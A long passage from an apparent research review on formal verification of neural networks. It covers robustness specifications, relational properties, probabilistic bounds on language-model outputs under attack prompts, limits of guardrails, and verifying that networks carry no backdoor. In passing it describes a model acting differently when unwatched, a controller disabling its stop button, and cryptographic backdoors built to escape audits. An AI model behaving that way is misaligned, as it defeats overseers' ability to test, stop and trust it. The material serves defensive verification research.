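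The mismatch is worse for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that limiting how much an attacker can change the input makes sense for image classifiers because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog should change the label, so it isn't an interesting attack. But a language model should never produce seriously harmful text, whatever the prompt, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) may look nothing like any ordinary request, so there is no natural prompt on which to centre a ball of allowed changes.

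### When the true label changes inside the ball

Local robustness is the wrong requirement if the correct label changes somewhere inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on an MNIST network in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Other researchers had proved that the network labels at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Changes of that size can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4.

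Tramèr and colleagues looked for images within this limit that people would read as a different digit. A program made 100 candidates by aligning test images with training images of other digits, and one of the researchers made 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. For 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

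The network gave 96% of the program's images their original label, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was correct throughout. When a certified ball contains a legible image of another digit, the certificate proves that the network mislabels that image.

This problem is most serious at large radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which changes of 16/255 to a colour photograph made a cat look like a shower curtain. The transformer benchmark in the competition allows changes of only 1/255. But a smaller radius does not entirely remove the problem. On MNIST, even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 did worse on the relabelled images than a network with no such training.

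A perfect measure of distance would place any two inputs with the same true label closer together than two inputs with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing it is as hard as solving the original task. This difficulty affects every method that needs a formal region of inputs with the same correct answer, including exact verification. Regions can still be good approximations, particularly small ones, but nobody should expect a perfect one for tasks such as recognising images.

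The same mismatch can make a verifier report violations that are not really errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the competition and examined whether its counterexamples were genuine. In one case, the original image was an untidy 0 that already looked rather like a 6. The verifier found a nearby image that the network classified as a 6, and a person could reasonably have done the same.

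Afzal and colleagues first used a panel of other classifiers as a substitute for a human expert, accepting a label if about 30% of the panel assigned it. On one MNIST network, with input changes of up to 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples (7%) were false alarms by this test. On one CIFAR-10 network, 12 of 615 (2%) were. They then checked the counterexamples by hand and found that the panel had missed many false alarms. They counted 79 (11%) for MNIST and 35 (6%) for CIFAR-10.

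They then kept the verifier but changed the property to allow any label that the panel accepted for the original image, so a network could label the untidy 0 as either a 0 or a 6. On the same MNIST network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples (3%), and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307. The problem was therefore mostly in the specification. However, the new specification depends on the labels accepted by nine other networks, which also make mistakes.

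### A narrow choice of properties

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (*The CAISAR Platform*, 2025) argue that research on verifying machine learning has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, above all local robustness. Like Bollig, they say local robustness is popular because it needs no definition of a correct classifier. They also blame the competition's specification language, which was designed with local robustness in mind. It can express limits on the inputs and outputs of one network, but not a comparison between two networks.

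The CAISAR platform shows that existing verifiers can check more than robustness around one input. One of its examples requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for every input whose five values lie between 0 and 1. CAISAR converts such properties into questions about a single combined network, which it can pass to existing verifiers without modifying them. ACAS Xu had already shown that useful regions need not be norm balls, since "intruder directly ahead and approaching" describes a range of real encounters. The focus on robustness around single inputs is largely due to habit and tools, although it remains to be seen how much verifying richer properties can establish about alignment.

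### Why keep such a simple problem?

Goodfellow and two co-authors intended the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, according to a later paper by Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the toy measure directly and seemed not to carry over. Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite later findings that robustness to small changes can also improve robustness to other kinds of change, and they regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical.

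Rando and colleagues also describe robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for security. An attacker who can make any change can make a small one, so a network that fails inside the ball cannot be secure against that attacker. This holds only if the true label stays the same inside the ball. It also concerns the worst case, and a network that fails only on patterns nobody will ever produce may be safe enough in practice. Still, the argument seems right as a claim about security, and it makes counterexamples valuable even if the ball is not a realistic model of attacks.

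Even this simple problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, according to Rando and colleagues. They think the field has since moved to language models, where problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. If researchers cannot make progress on limited problems, they argue, there is little hope for vaguer ones. They also present the opposing view that the toy problem was always a proxy, and that researchers are now right to deal with the full complexity of real attackers. Both kinds of work seem worth doing, and Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating attacks on a poorly defined problem can be valuable when the potential harm is clear.

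Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They describe the old limits on image changes as "tractable but incomplete", and want language model research to have more problems that are as easy to measure. Among other things, they propose testing for one type of harm at a time, because a single score that combines toxicity with copyright infringement is hard to interpret.

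Attacks and certificates complement each other. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate gives an upper bound. An exact verifier that runs to the end makes the two bounds equal. This would have been useful in research on image defences, where Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposals that turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported. On a network small enough to verify, exact results can show how much a new attack misses, and no later attack can overturn them.

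Language models have neither reliable automated attacks nor certificates. Schwinn and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence of safety. Certificates are even harder to obtain, because the models are so large and language is so complex. Rando and colleagues suggest toy problems that could take the place of the norm ball, such as jailbreaks restricted to a prefix of fixed length. Such a problem would have a definite answer for any model once someone had defined which outputs count as a failure. For the models people use, however, Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of certification makes reliable testing even more important. Their argument mainly supports stating objectives as precisely as verification requires, including in work that will never use a verifier.

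## Can a property over an input region state what alignment asks for?

An objective for a verifier has to be written in a language the verifier can parse, usually VNN-LIB, the language used in VNN-COMP. Whether a request to an AI system can become a specification depends partly on what VNN-LIB can express and partly on whether anyone can define the words in the request.

### What VNN-LIB can express

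The first version of VNN-LIB dealt with one network that has one input vector and one output vector. Alberti and colleagues write out what a specification in it amounts to:

for every x, if a ≤ x ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d, and f_p(x) ≤ f_k(x) for every k in K.

Here a and b hold the lowest and highest permitted value of each input, and c and d do the same for the outputs. K lists the outputs that must be at least as large as output p.

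A VNN-LIB file describes a violation for the verifier to look for, so the writer has to negate the property. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, the file gives ranges for the five inputs and the condition that "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Even simple properties can need long files. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness for an image classifier with 792 inputs, which takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They also list properties that the first version of VNN-LIB could not express without special tools, such as comparisons between two networks or conditions on hidden neurons.

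Version 2.0 removes these restrictions. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced it in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its formal basis. A specification can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can mark two of them as copies of the same network. It can also refer to values inside a network, so it can describe regions of a model's activations. The standard defines subsets of the language too, because a verifier may support only part of it.

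A single query still cannot combine "for all" with "there exists". According to Roy and colleagues, every query tests whether some choice of inputs makes all the listed conditions true. If none does, then for every choice at least one condition fails, so the language can express "for all" statements about any number of inputs.

### Comparing two runs of one network

Suppose a network scores loan applicants for risk, and more missed payments must never lower the score. Wurm notes that regulators impose such rules in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification declares the network twice, with a separate applicant as the input to each copy. The verifier then searches for two applicants who differ only in missed payments, where the one with more missed payments gets the lower score. If no such pair exists, the network is monotone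 in missed payments.

Several other useful properties have the same form:

- **Counterfactual fairness:** changing a protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, never changes the decision.
- **Non-interference:** two inputs with the same public entries always produce the same output, whatever their secret entries are.
- **Global robustness:** any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ of each other, throughout the input domain.

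Global robustness avoids the problem that Izza and Marques-Silva found with requiring local robustness everywhere. A network can satisfy global robustness at every input because the property concerns a numerical score, which can change gradually, rather than a label, which has to change abruptly somewhere.

Wurm proves that checking monotonicity, counterfactual fairness or non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is checking an ordinary input-output property. An existing verifier can therefore check them after another program duplicates the network and links the inputs of the two copies.

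In practice, verification can still take much longer. If k ReLUs are undecided in each copy, the two copies together have up to 2^(2k) cases. With k = 30, a search at a thousand cases per second could take 37 million years, compared with 12 days for one copy. Relational properties also tend to cover the whole input domain instead of a small ball, which leaves more ReLUs undecided.

Much of this difficulty comes from bounding the two copies separately. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead track the difference between each neuron's values in the two copies. Their tool, SABRE, splits a problem into one case where a chosen difference is positive and another where it is negative. In their small worked example, splitting on an ordinary neuron bounded the difference between the two outputs to between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting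 on a difference gave a narrower range, from −0.067 to 0.15.

On 817 problems from ACAS Xu and small image classifiers, SABRE solved more than methods that split on ordinary neurons. But it is incomplete, because it can determine which copy's neuron has the larger input without determining whether either ReLU is active, which leaves some looseness. Relational properties are now easy to write down, but the tools for proving them are less mature than those for local robustness.

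### Combining "for all" with "there exists"

Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks. If a secret attribute was correlated with anything in the training data, the network will probably depend on it slightly, and Wurm expects it to fail the test by a margin too small to matter. Wurm proposes a weaker requirement, output indistinguishability, which compares two groups of inputs A₁ and A₂:

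for every x in A₁ there exists an x′ in A₂ such that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most δ,

and the same with the groups exchanged. An auditor could use it to ask whether a network's outputs reveal which group an input came from.

A counterexample to this statement is much harder to check. Someone who claims that a particular x has no match in A₂ must show that every x′ in A₂ gives a different enough output, which is a verification problem in itself. Wurm shows that the property belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above ordinary verification, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems there. (The question of whether a network has a backdoor trigger also mixes the two quantifiers.)

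A tolerance can be stated without this mixture, by requiring that any two inputs with the same public entries produce outputs within δ of each other. This requirement uses only "for all", so it is no harder in theory than monotonicity, and it also ignores dependence too slight to matter. It may be the better requirement for alignment. Suppose a model performs task 1 and refuses task 2 when people are watching, and does the reverse when they are not. The set of outputs is the same in both situations, so the model satisfies output indistinguishability perfectly, even though its behaviour on each task has changed. Comparing the two situations task by task would reveal the change.

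### From words to vectors

People make requests about things such as aircraft, pedestrians and lies, but a verifier works on vectors of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They describe an embedding function e, which turns an object into the input vector of the network f, and an unembedding function u, which turns the output vector back into something people recognise. The request is about the whole chain u(f(e(object))), but the verifier proves a statement only about f.

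For ACAS Xu the gap is small, because e collects five measurements and u picks the lowest score. For a photograph, e includes the lighting and the camera, and nobody can write down the set of pixel vectors it produces from scenes that contain a pedestrian. For a chatbot, turning text into tokens is simple, but requests for help with a crime are similar in meaning and may have no words in common. Alberti and colleagues say that it is often impractical, if not impossible, to specify what a network should do with images or text.

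Five requests show where the missing definitions would have to go:

| Request | Inputs covered | Required outputs | Missing definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never print a certain password | All prompts up to a fixed length | Any text without the password | None |
| Never give harmful instructions | All prompts up to a fixed length | Any text that is not harmful | Harmful text |
| Answer honestly | All questions | Answers that agree with what the model believes | The model's beliefs |
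| Accept shutdown | All situations in which an authorised person tells the system to stop | Stopping without resistance | Authorised instructions; resistance |
| Behave the same when unobserved | Pairs of situations that differ only in whether anyone is watching | The same behaviour in both | Being watched; the same behaviour |

For harmful instructions, the input set is easy to define but the output set is not. As in the earlier example of biological weapons, a classifier that scores text can replace the missing definition, but the proof then can't rule out harmful outputs that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

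**Honesty.** A model can honestly give a false answer if it is mistaken, so even a complete list of true answers would not define honesty. The specification would have to refer to the model's beliefs. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on hidden values, so someone could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) and require the answer to agree with the probe. The proof would then show honesty only if the probe detects the model's beliefs.

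A relational property needs no probe. It requires the model to give the same answer to a question and its rewording, and opposite answers to a claim and its negation. An honest model with consistent beliefs would pass, but so would a model that lied consistently. A counterexample would still be worth investigating.

A simple shutdown requirement is no harder to write than an ACAS Xu property. Suppose a small control network chooses the highest-scoring of ten actions, and one of its inputs is 1 when an operator has pressed the stop button. The specification is that "stop" has the highest score whenever this input is 1. A current verifier might well prove that the network satisfies it.

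This proof would not rule out an action that prevents the button from working later. The network could cut the wire while the input was still 0, and then the condition in the specification would never arise. Whether an action disables the button depends on the surroundings as well as on the network, so a specification that excluded such actions would need a model of the world over several time steps. For a language model, it is also difficult to recognise an authorised instruction in text, because anyone can type "I am your operator".

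**Behaviour when unobserved.** The formula for counterfactual fairness would fit this request if "being watched" were a single input. The specification would change that input, keep everything else the same, and require the same action. The result would be very valuable because it would complement testing. Testers can only see what a system does when they are watching, and this property would show that their findings also hold when they aren't. (A system that behaved badly in both situations would satisfy the property, so the tests would still be necessary.)

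A language model has no such input. It may infer that it is being tested from the style of a question, an implausible company name or a date. The verifier could compare prompts with and without a particular sentence about monitoring, but the proof would cover only that sentence. To cover every possible clue, one would have to define all the pairs of texts that differ only in the evidence of being watched.

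Some alignment requirements concern a system's motives. Two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same input-output properties, so no such property can distinguish a model that refuses a request because it is harmful from one that refuses because it expects to be caught. This limitation would hardly matter for safety if a proof ruled out harmful behavior on every input, because the model could never act on the bad motive. But real proofs cover limited regions, and people ask about motives largely to predict what a system will do outside those regions. Motives may also affect how a system changes under further training, which a proof about the present network does not cover.

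### BEAVER: every answer to one prompt

A specification that relies on a classifier can still be informative, and researchers have used such specifications to prove results about large language models. The BEAVER verifier (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a model, one prompt and an oracle, and calculates bounds on the probability that the oracle will accept the model's response. The oracle is a fixed program that accepts or rejects each complete response. It may be a list of forbidden strings, a code scanner or a trained classifier, as long as it always returns the same result for the same response.

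Ordinary verifiers cover many inputs to a network that gives one output for each. BEAVER covers a single input but considers all the responses a model might sample. It avoids most of the problem of scale because it runs the model and reads the probability of each possible next token, without analysing the inside of the network.

BEAVER stores these probabilities in a tree, called a token trie. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and the probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities along its path. BEAVER repeatedly picks the most probable node that it has not yet dealt with. If the node is an unfinished response, BEAVER runs the model once and adds all the possible next tokens as new nodes. If the response is finished, the oracle judges it. At every stage,

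lower bound = total probability of the finished responses that the oracle has accepted,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the finished responses that the oracle has rejected.

Suppose a model has only two words, "Sorry" and "4711", and can also stop at any point. The prompt asks for a door code, and the oracle rejects any response that contains "4711". The search might begin like this:

| Step | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
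|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty response | "Sorry" 0.70, "4711" 0.25, stop 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it after "Sorry" | Stop 0.56, "4711" 0.105, "Sorry" 0.035 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge the finished response "Sorry" | Accepted | 0.56 | 1 |
| Run the model after "4711" | Stop 0.225, "Sorry" 0.015, "4711" 0.01 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Judge the finished response "4711" | Rejected | 0.56 | 0.775 |

The probabilities in the table are for whole paths, so "Sorry" followed by stopping has probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. After three runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable response is certain to be between 0.56 and 0.775. More runs would narrow the range. BEAVER can also reject every continuation as soon as "4711" appears, because no later word can undo it. This would lower the upper bound to 0.645 after only two runs.

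The real tree has more than 100,000 branches at every node, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable ones and treats the rest as unresolved. The bounds are still valid, but wider. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order can resolve every response above a given probability with fewer model runs.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: revealing email addresses, completing computer code insecurely, and continuing offensive text. They called a prompt "risky" if BEAVER proved that the chance of an acceptable response was below 90%, "safe" if it proved that the chance was at least 90%, and "open" if the bounds could not settle the matter. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. For two of the tasks, the counts were:

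| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a method that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method did, with less than a quarter as many runs of the model.

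They then used BEAVER to check whether a reasoning model's final answer is as safe as the reasoning before it. For two models, they looked at cases where the reasoning contained a draft of the code that the oracle accepted. BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

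These are proofs about models far larger than anything in VNN-COMP, but they cover very short responses. The limit was 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 tokens (about 25 words) for the other tasks. The number of probable responses grows quickly with length, so the method would need much more computation for a page of text. The results also apply only when a model samples directly from its own probabilities, and many deployed systems adjust those probabilities before sampling.

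BEAVER can prove that a prompt is risky more easily than it can prove that one is very safe. To call a prompt risky, it only has to find rejected responses with a total probability above 10%. A prompt it calls "safe" may still produce a bad response up to one time in ten, which would be unacceptable if that response could be catastrophic. To prove that the chance is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. On the toxicity task, the gap between its bounds for Qwen3-4B averaged 0.22.

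Fixing the prompt is also a severe restriction when attackers can choose their own, and nobody could check every possible prompt one at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues instead draw prompts at random from a set of attacks and use standard statistics to generalise to the whole set. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their privacy attacks are risky for each of the five models. Because an attacker may invent prompts outside the set, a low percentage would be much weaker evidence of safety than a high one is of danger.

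Finally, BEAVER's results depend on its oracle. In the toxicity task this was a classifier called Detoxify, and a response counted as toxic if it or any opening part of it scored at least 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, but reply that benchmarks and red-teaming depend on the same oracles. That is a good defence of BEAVER as an improvement on sampling. But removing the sampling error does not remove the classifier's errors, and for a request such as "never help anyone make a weapon" these may well be the larger problem.

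### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

Even a precisely defined policy may be impossible to enforce exactly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text and a policy that is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that passes or blocks each output, and it is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some program can always determine whether a given text is forbidden.

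If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a given text is forbidden. They can try all prompts and random choices in turn until the model produces the text, which must happen eventually, and then check whether the guard blocks it. Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct them from a list and obtain an exact guard.

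A program can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no program can always tell whether another program will delete a user's files, even though the meaning of a policy against doing so is clear. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M without touching any files and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files exactly when M eventually stops. A guard that enforced the policy perfectly could therefore determine whether any program M ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic, and for one that forbids messages which lead an idealised reader, who carries out every instruction exactly, to a harmful act. They add that the result about messages is not a theorem about persuading people.

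A guard for an undecidable policy can still be sound, which here means it blocks every forbidden output. For example, if a programming language has only one command for deleting files, a guard could block every program that contains that command. It would never let a deletion through, but it would also block harmless programs in which the command never runs. The theorem implies that every sound guard for an undecidable policy blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. An incomplete verifier is over-cautious in much the same way.

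The theorem implies less about real systems than it might seem to. Amer and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a model with a limit on the length of its outputs. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, although there may be no general method for constructing one. The theorem also allows a guard's mistakes to be extremely rare in practice. For any distribution of outputs and any rate above zero, there is a sound guard that blocks permitted outputs less often than that, although nobody may know how to find it. But if a guard is not sound, an attacker would look for whatever mistakes remain.

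Changing the policy can also make an exact check possible. "This program deletes no files in its first 1,000 steps" is decidable, because a guard can run the program in isolation for 1,000 steps and check whether it deletes any. Alternatively, a monitor can watch the program as it runs and stop it just before it deletes a file. Amer and colleagues prove that this enforces the policy exactly if the monitor can observe and stop every action. For a system that acts through a fixed set of commands, controlling the commands may therefore be easier than judging in advance the text that leads to them.

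Amer and colleagues argue that a guard which blocks permitted outputs may withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needs, so overblocking should not be assumed safe. They give no example of a filter that has done such harm. How much it matters surely depends on the task, since someone could die if a medical assistant withholds a correct warning, whereas a coding assistant that rejects some harmless programs is a nuisance.

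Amer and colleagues explain that the theorem does not show that detecting deception is impossible, because someone must first define which outputs or computations count as deceptive. Undecidability is an obstacle for policies that people have already defined, and no one has yet defined honesty in that way.

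## Can exact verification show that a network has no backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. In a common attack on image classifiers, the attacker stamps a small pattern, such as a white square, on some of the training images and gives those images the same wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally, but it assigns the attacker's label to almost any image with the square.

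Tests on ordinary inputs rarely reveal a backdoor because those inputs don't contain the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for loan decisions. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on its own records, but it would not notice that the network approves anyone who alters the last digits of the requested amount in a way that only the firm knows. The firm could sell that knowledge to applicants.

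A verifier might find such a backdoor. The specification looks easier to write than one for honesty, because the attacker wants the network to output a particular label.

### One trigger for every input

In Wurm's formulation, a network has a backdoor for the target label t if

there exists a trigger τ such that, for every x in A, F(x with τ) = t.

A is a set of inputs, F(x) is the network's label for x, and "x with τ" is x after the trigger τ has replaced the values in one fixed patch. Stating local robustness requires only the quantifier "for every".

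The extra "there exists" makes evidence harder to check. Running the network once confirms a robustness counterexample, but confirming a trigger means showing that it works on every input in A, which is itself a verification problem. A proof that no backdoor exists must show that every possible trigger fails on at least one input in A.

A larger input set makes a robustness guarantee stronger but a guarantee against backdoors weaker, because a trigger then has to succeed on more inputs to count. Suppose A, the input set for the backdoor proof, contained every possible arrangement of pixels. A real backdoor that worked on every photograph might fail on one picture of television static, and a verifier could then correctly report that no trigger exists. A useful proof needs a set of realistic images, and nobody can define that set formally.

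### Checking every position of a patch

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) avoid this problem by using a finite set of real test images. They check whether any patch of a given size, placed at the same position in each image, makes the network give all of them the target label. The requirement that the patch work on every input then becomes a list of conditions on the patch, one for each image. If no patch meets all the conditions, no patch can work on every image in a larger set that includes these images.

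For one network, patch size, target label and set of images, the procedure is:

1. Choose a position. Let the pixels in the patch take any values from 0 to 1, the same for every image, and leave all other pixels unchanged.
2. For each image, compute bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds show that the target label cannot win on some image, rule out this position and go on to the next.
3. Otherwise, combine the conditions from all the images and ask a solver for a patch that meets them.
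4. Run the network on any patch the solver finds. If it really works on every image, return "unsafe" together with the patch. If it doesn't, search for a working patch by numerical optimisation, and mark the position as undecided if that fails too.
5. After the last position, return "safe" if every position has been ruled out, and "unknown" otherwise.

A single image that resists all patches at a position rules out that position, which saves a lot of work. The bounds come from linear relaxation, so the method is incomplete and can leave some positions undecided. An exact verifier could in principle settle these, but it would have to analyse all the images together because they share a patch. With five images and ten undecided ReLUs for each, there are up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

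The number of positions is manageable for small images. A 3-by-3 patch fits on a 28-by-28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so ten target labels give 6,760 combinations of position and label. With 256 shades of grey, each position has 256^9 (about 5 × 10^21) possible patches, but the bounds cover all of them at once. A 224-by-224 photograph with 1,000 possible labels would give about 49 million combinations for a patch of the same size.

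Pham and Sun tested 51 MNIST networks that they had no reason to suspect of tampering. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 units each, and the other six were larger. Using up to 100 images for each of the ten labels, the verdict was "safe" in 455 of 510 cases (89%), including every case for the six larger networks. Verification took between 14 seconds and almost six hours for the small networks, and between six minutes and four hours for the larger ones. Networks with the smooth tanh activation function took about ten times as long as the others and had more undecided cases.

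These verdicts rule out only patches that work on every selected image, but real backdoors sometimes fail. A trigger that works on 99% of images has only a 37% chance of working on all of 100 randomly chosen images, so a network could easily contain such a trigger and still receive a "safe" verdict.

### From a set of images to a success rate

Pham and Sun therefore add a statistical test. If some trigger works on a fraction θ of all images, it works on every image in a random set of K images with probability θ^K, so the procedure can return "safe" for at most 1 − θ^K of such sets. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, this limit is 41%. If the procedure returns "safe" for clearly more than 41% of random sets, the network probably has no trigger of this size that works on 90% of images.

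The test draws new sets until it has enough evidence, with error rates of 1% in Pham and Sun's example. For a small ReLU network and target label 0, it stopped after 95 sets, the minimum under their settings, so all 95 were found "safe". For target label 2, it needed 188 sets.

The full test covered six of the small networks. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, it excluded triggers for all ten labels on three networks and for nine labels on a fourth. It took an average of 32 minutes per label for a ReLU network with about 8,000 parameters and 5.7 hours for one with about 50,000. On the larger of the two tanh networks, every run reached the ten-hour limit.

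Triggers that work less often are harder to exclude. For θ = 0.8 and K = 10, more than 89% of the sets must come back "safe", and the test needs at least 206 sets. An attacker who can try several times may settle for a trigger that works half the time. Excluding such a trigger with K = 5 would require about 97% of the sets to come back "safe".

On the smaller tanh network, the procedure found two patches that each forced a label on at least 80% of images, although nobody had planted a backdoor. A verifier can determine whether a trigger exists but not whether anyone put it there. This distinction hardly matters for security, since an attacker could use a trigger whether or not it was planted, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated.

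Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data, in which a fifth of the images carried a white square. The poisoning produced a working backdoor in 33 of the networks, and the method recovered exactly this square from all 33, taking about 50 seconds for each. This test was easier than a real audit because Pham and Sun searched using images they already knew the square worked on.

All of these guarantees depend on the auditor choosing the right family of triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the shape of the patch can check a larger square that covers it. The proof stays valid, but the verifier is more likely to return "unknown". A backdoor may also affect only some images. If a face recogniser mistakes Bob for Alice only when Bob wears the trigger, the auditor has to search with pictures of Bob. The method does not cover backdoors that activate only on certain hardware or at a certain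 numerical precision, or most triggers that vary from image to image, such as a realistic reflection in a window. An attacker who knows which family the auditor will check can choose a trigger outside it.

### Why a few robustness queries are not enough

A 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels has only 512 possible patterns. For each pattern, position and target label, an auditor could run one ordinary verification query, which checks whether every input in A gets that label once it carries the patch. With 676 positions and ten labels, this takes about 3.5 million queries, which is feasible if each is fast. But a 10-by-10 patch has 2^100, or about 10^30, black-and-white patterns, which is too many to test this way.

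Wurm shows that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in their statements. Problems with a single quantifier, such as finding a counterexample or proving robustness, are in the first level. Problems of the form "there exists, for all" are in the second. Wurm proves that detecting triggers whose values come from a finite alphabet is complete for the second level, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem of that form.

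The proof uses the networks that count how many of a formula's m clauses an assignment satisfies. Wurm puts some of the formula's variables in the patch and the rest in the other inputs. The first output is the number of satisfied clauses, and the second is the constant m − ½, so the second is larger exactly when at least one clause is unsatisfied. A trigger for the second label is therefore a setting of the patch variables that makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard complete problem for the second level.

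If triggers could always be detected with a number of robustness queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that adding more alternations would no longer make problems harder. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse. The theorem does not make checking small patches infeasible, because the number of possible patterns becomes unmanageable only as the patch grows. It also concerns the worst case, and Wurm notes that individual networks may still be easy to check.

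It is an open question whether detection is equally hard when the trigger can take any real values. Wurm's proof fails in that case because the attacker could set a variable to ½, which makes both the variable and its negation count as false. Many tools search over continuous values, and Wurm suggests that this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. This explanation seems more convincing for black-and-white patches than for ordinary images, where a pixel with 256 shades can get so close to ½ that the effect is almost the same.

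### Backdoors that rely on cryptography

Wurm's theorem is about the hardest networks that could exist. Goldwasser and colleagues instead consider what a malicious trainer could build deliberately.

The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The trainer adds a signature checker that treats one part of each input to the network as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. An auditor without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. This is true even if the auditor can read all the weights, although the auditor might then notice the signature checker.

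Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction also hides the tampering. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden weights are random and training sets only the output weights. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method but replaces the random numbers with others that conceal a secret pattern. In the version with cosine activations, adding this pattern to an input changes its label. Even given the weights and the training data, no efficient program can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction exists for ReLU networks.

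A sound verifier would never certify such a network as robust, because the network's inputs have close neighbours with different labels. But an efficient verifier could not certify honest networks of this kind either, because its answers would then distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. This limit does not apply to an exact verifier with unlimited time. In practice, though, the verifier would run out of time on a network with the first construction, because finding the counterexample would amount to forging a signature.

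Users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Mangal and colleagues propose that a system decline every input it cannot certify at radius δ. A backdoor that relies on changes smaller than δ then has no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that averages the network's output over noisy copies of the input. Both defences fail if the backdoor uses larger changes, and a trainer who knows the limit can build one that does.

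Further training is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A supplier could also provide a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure. That proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the second construction changes only those.

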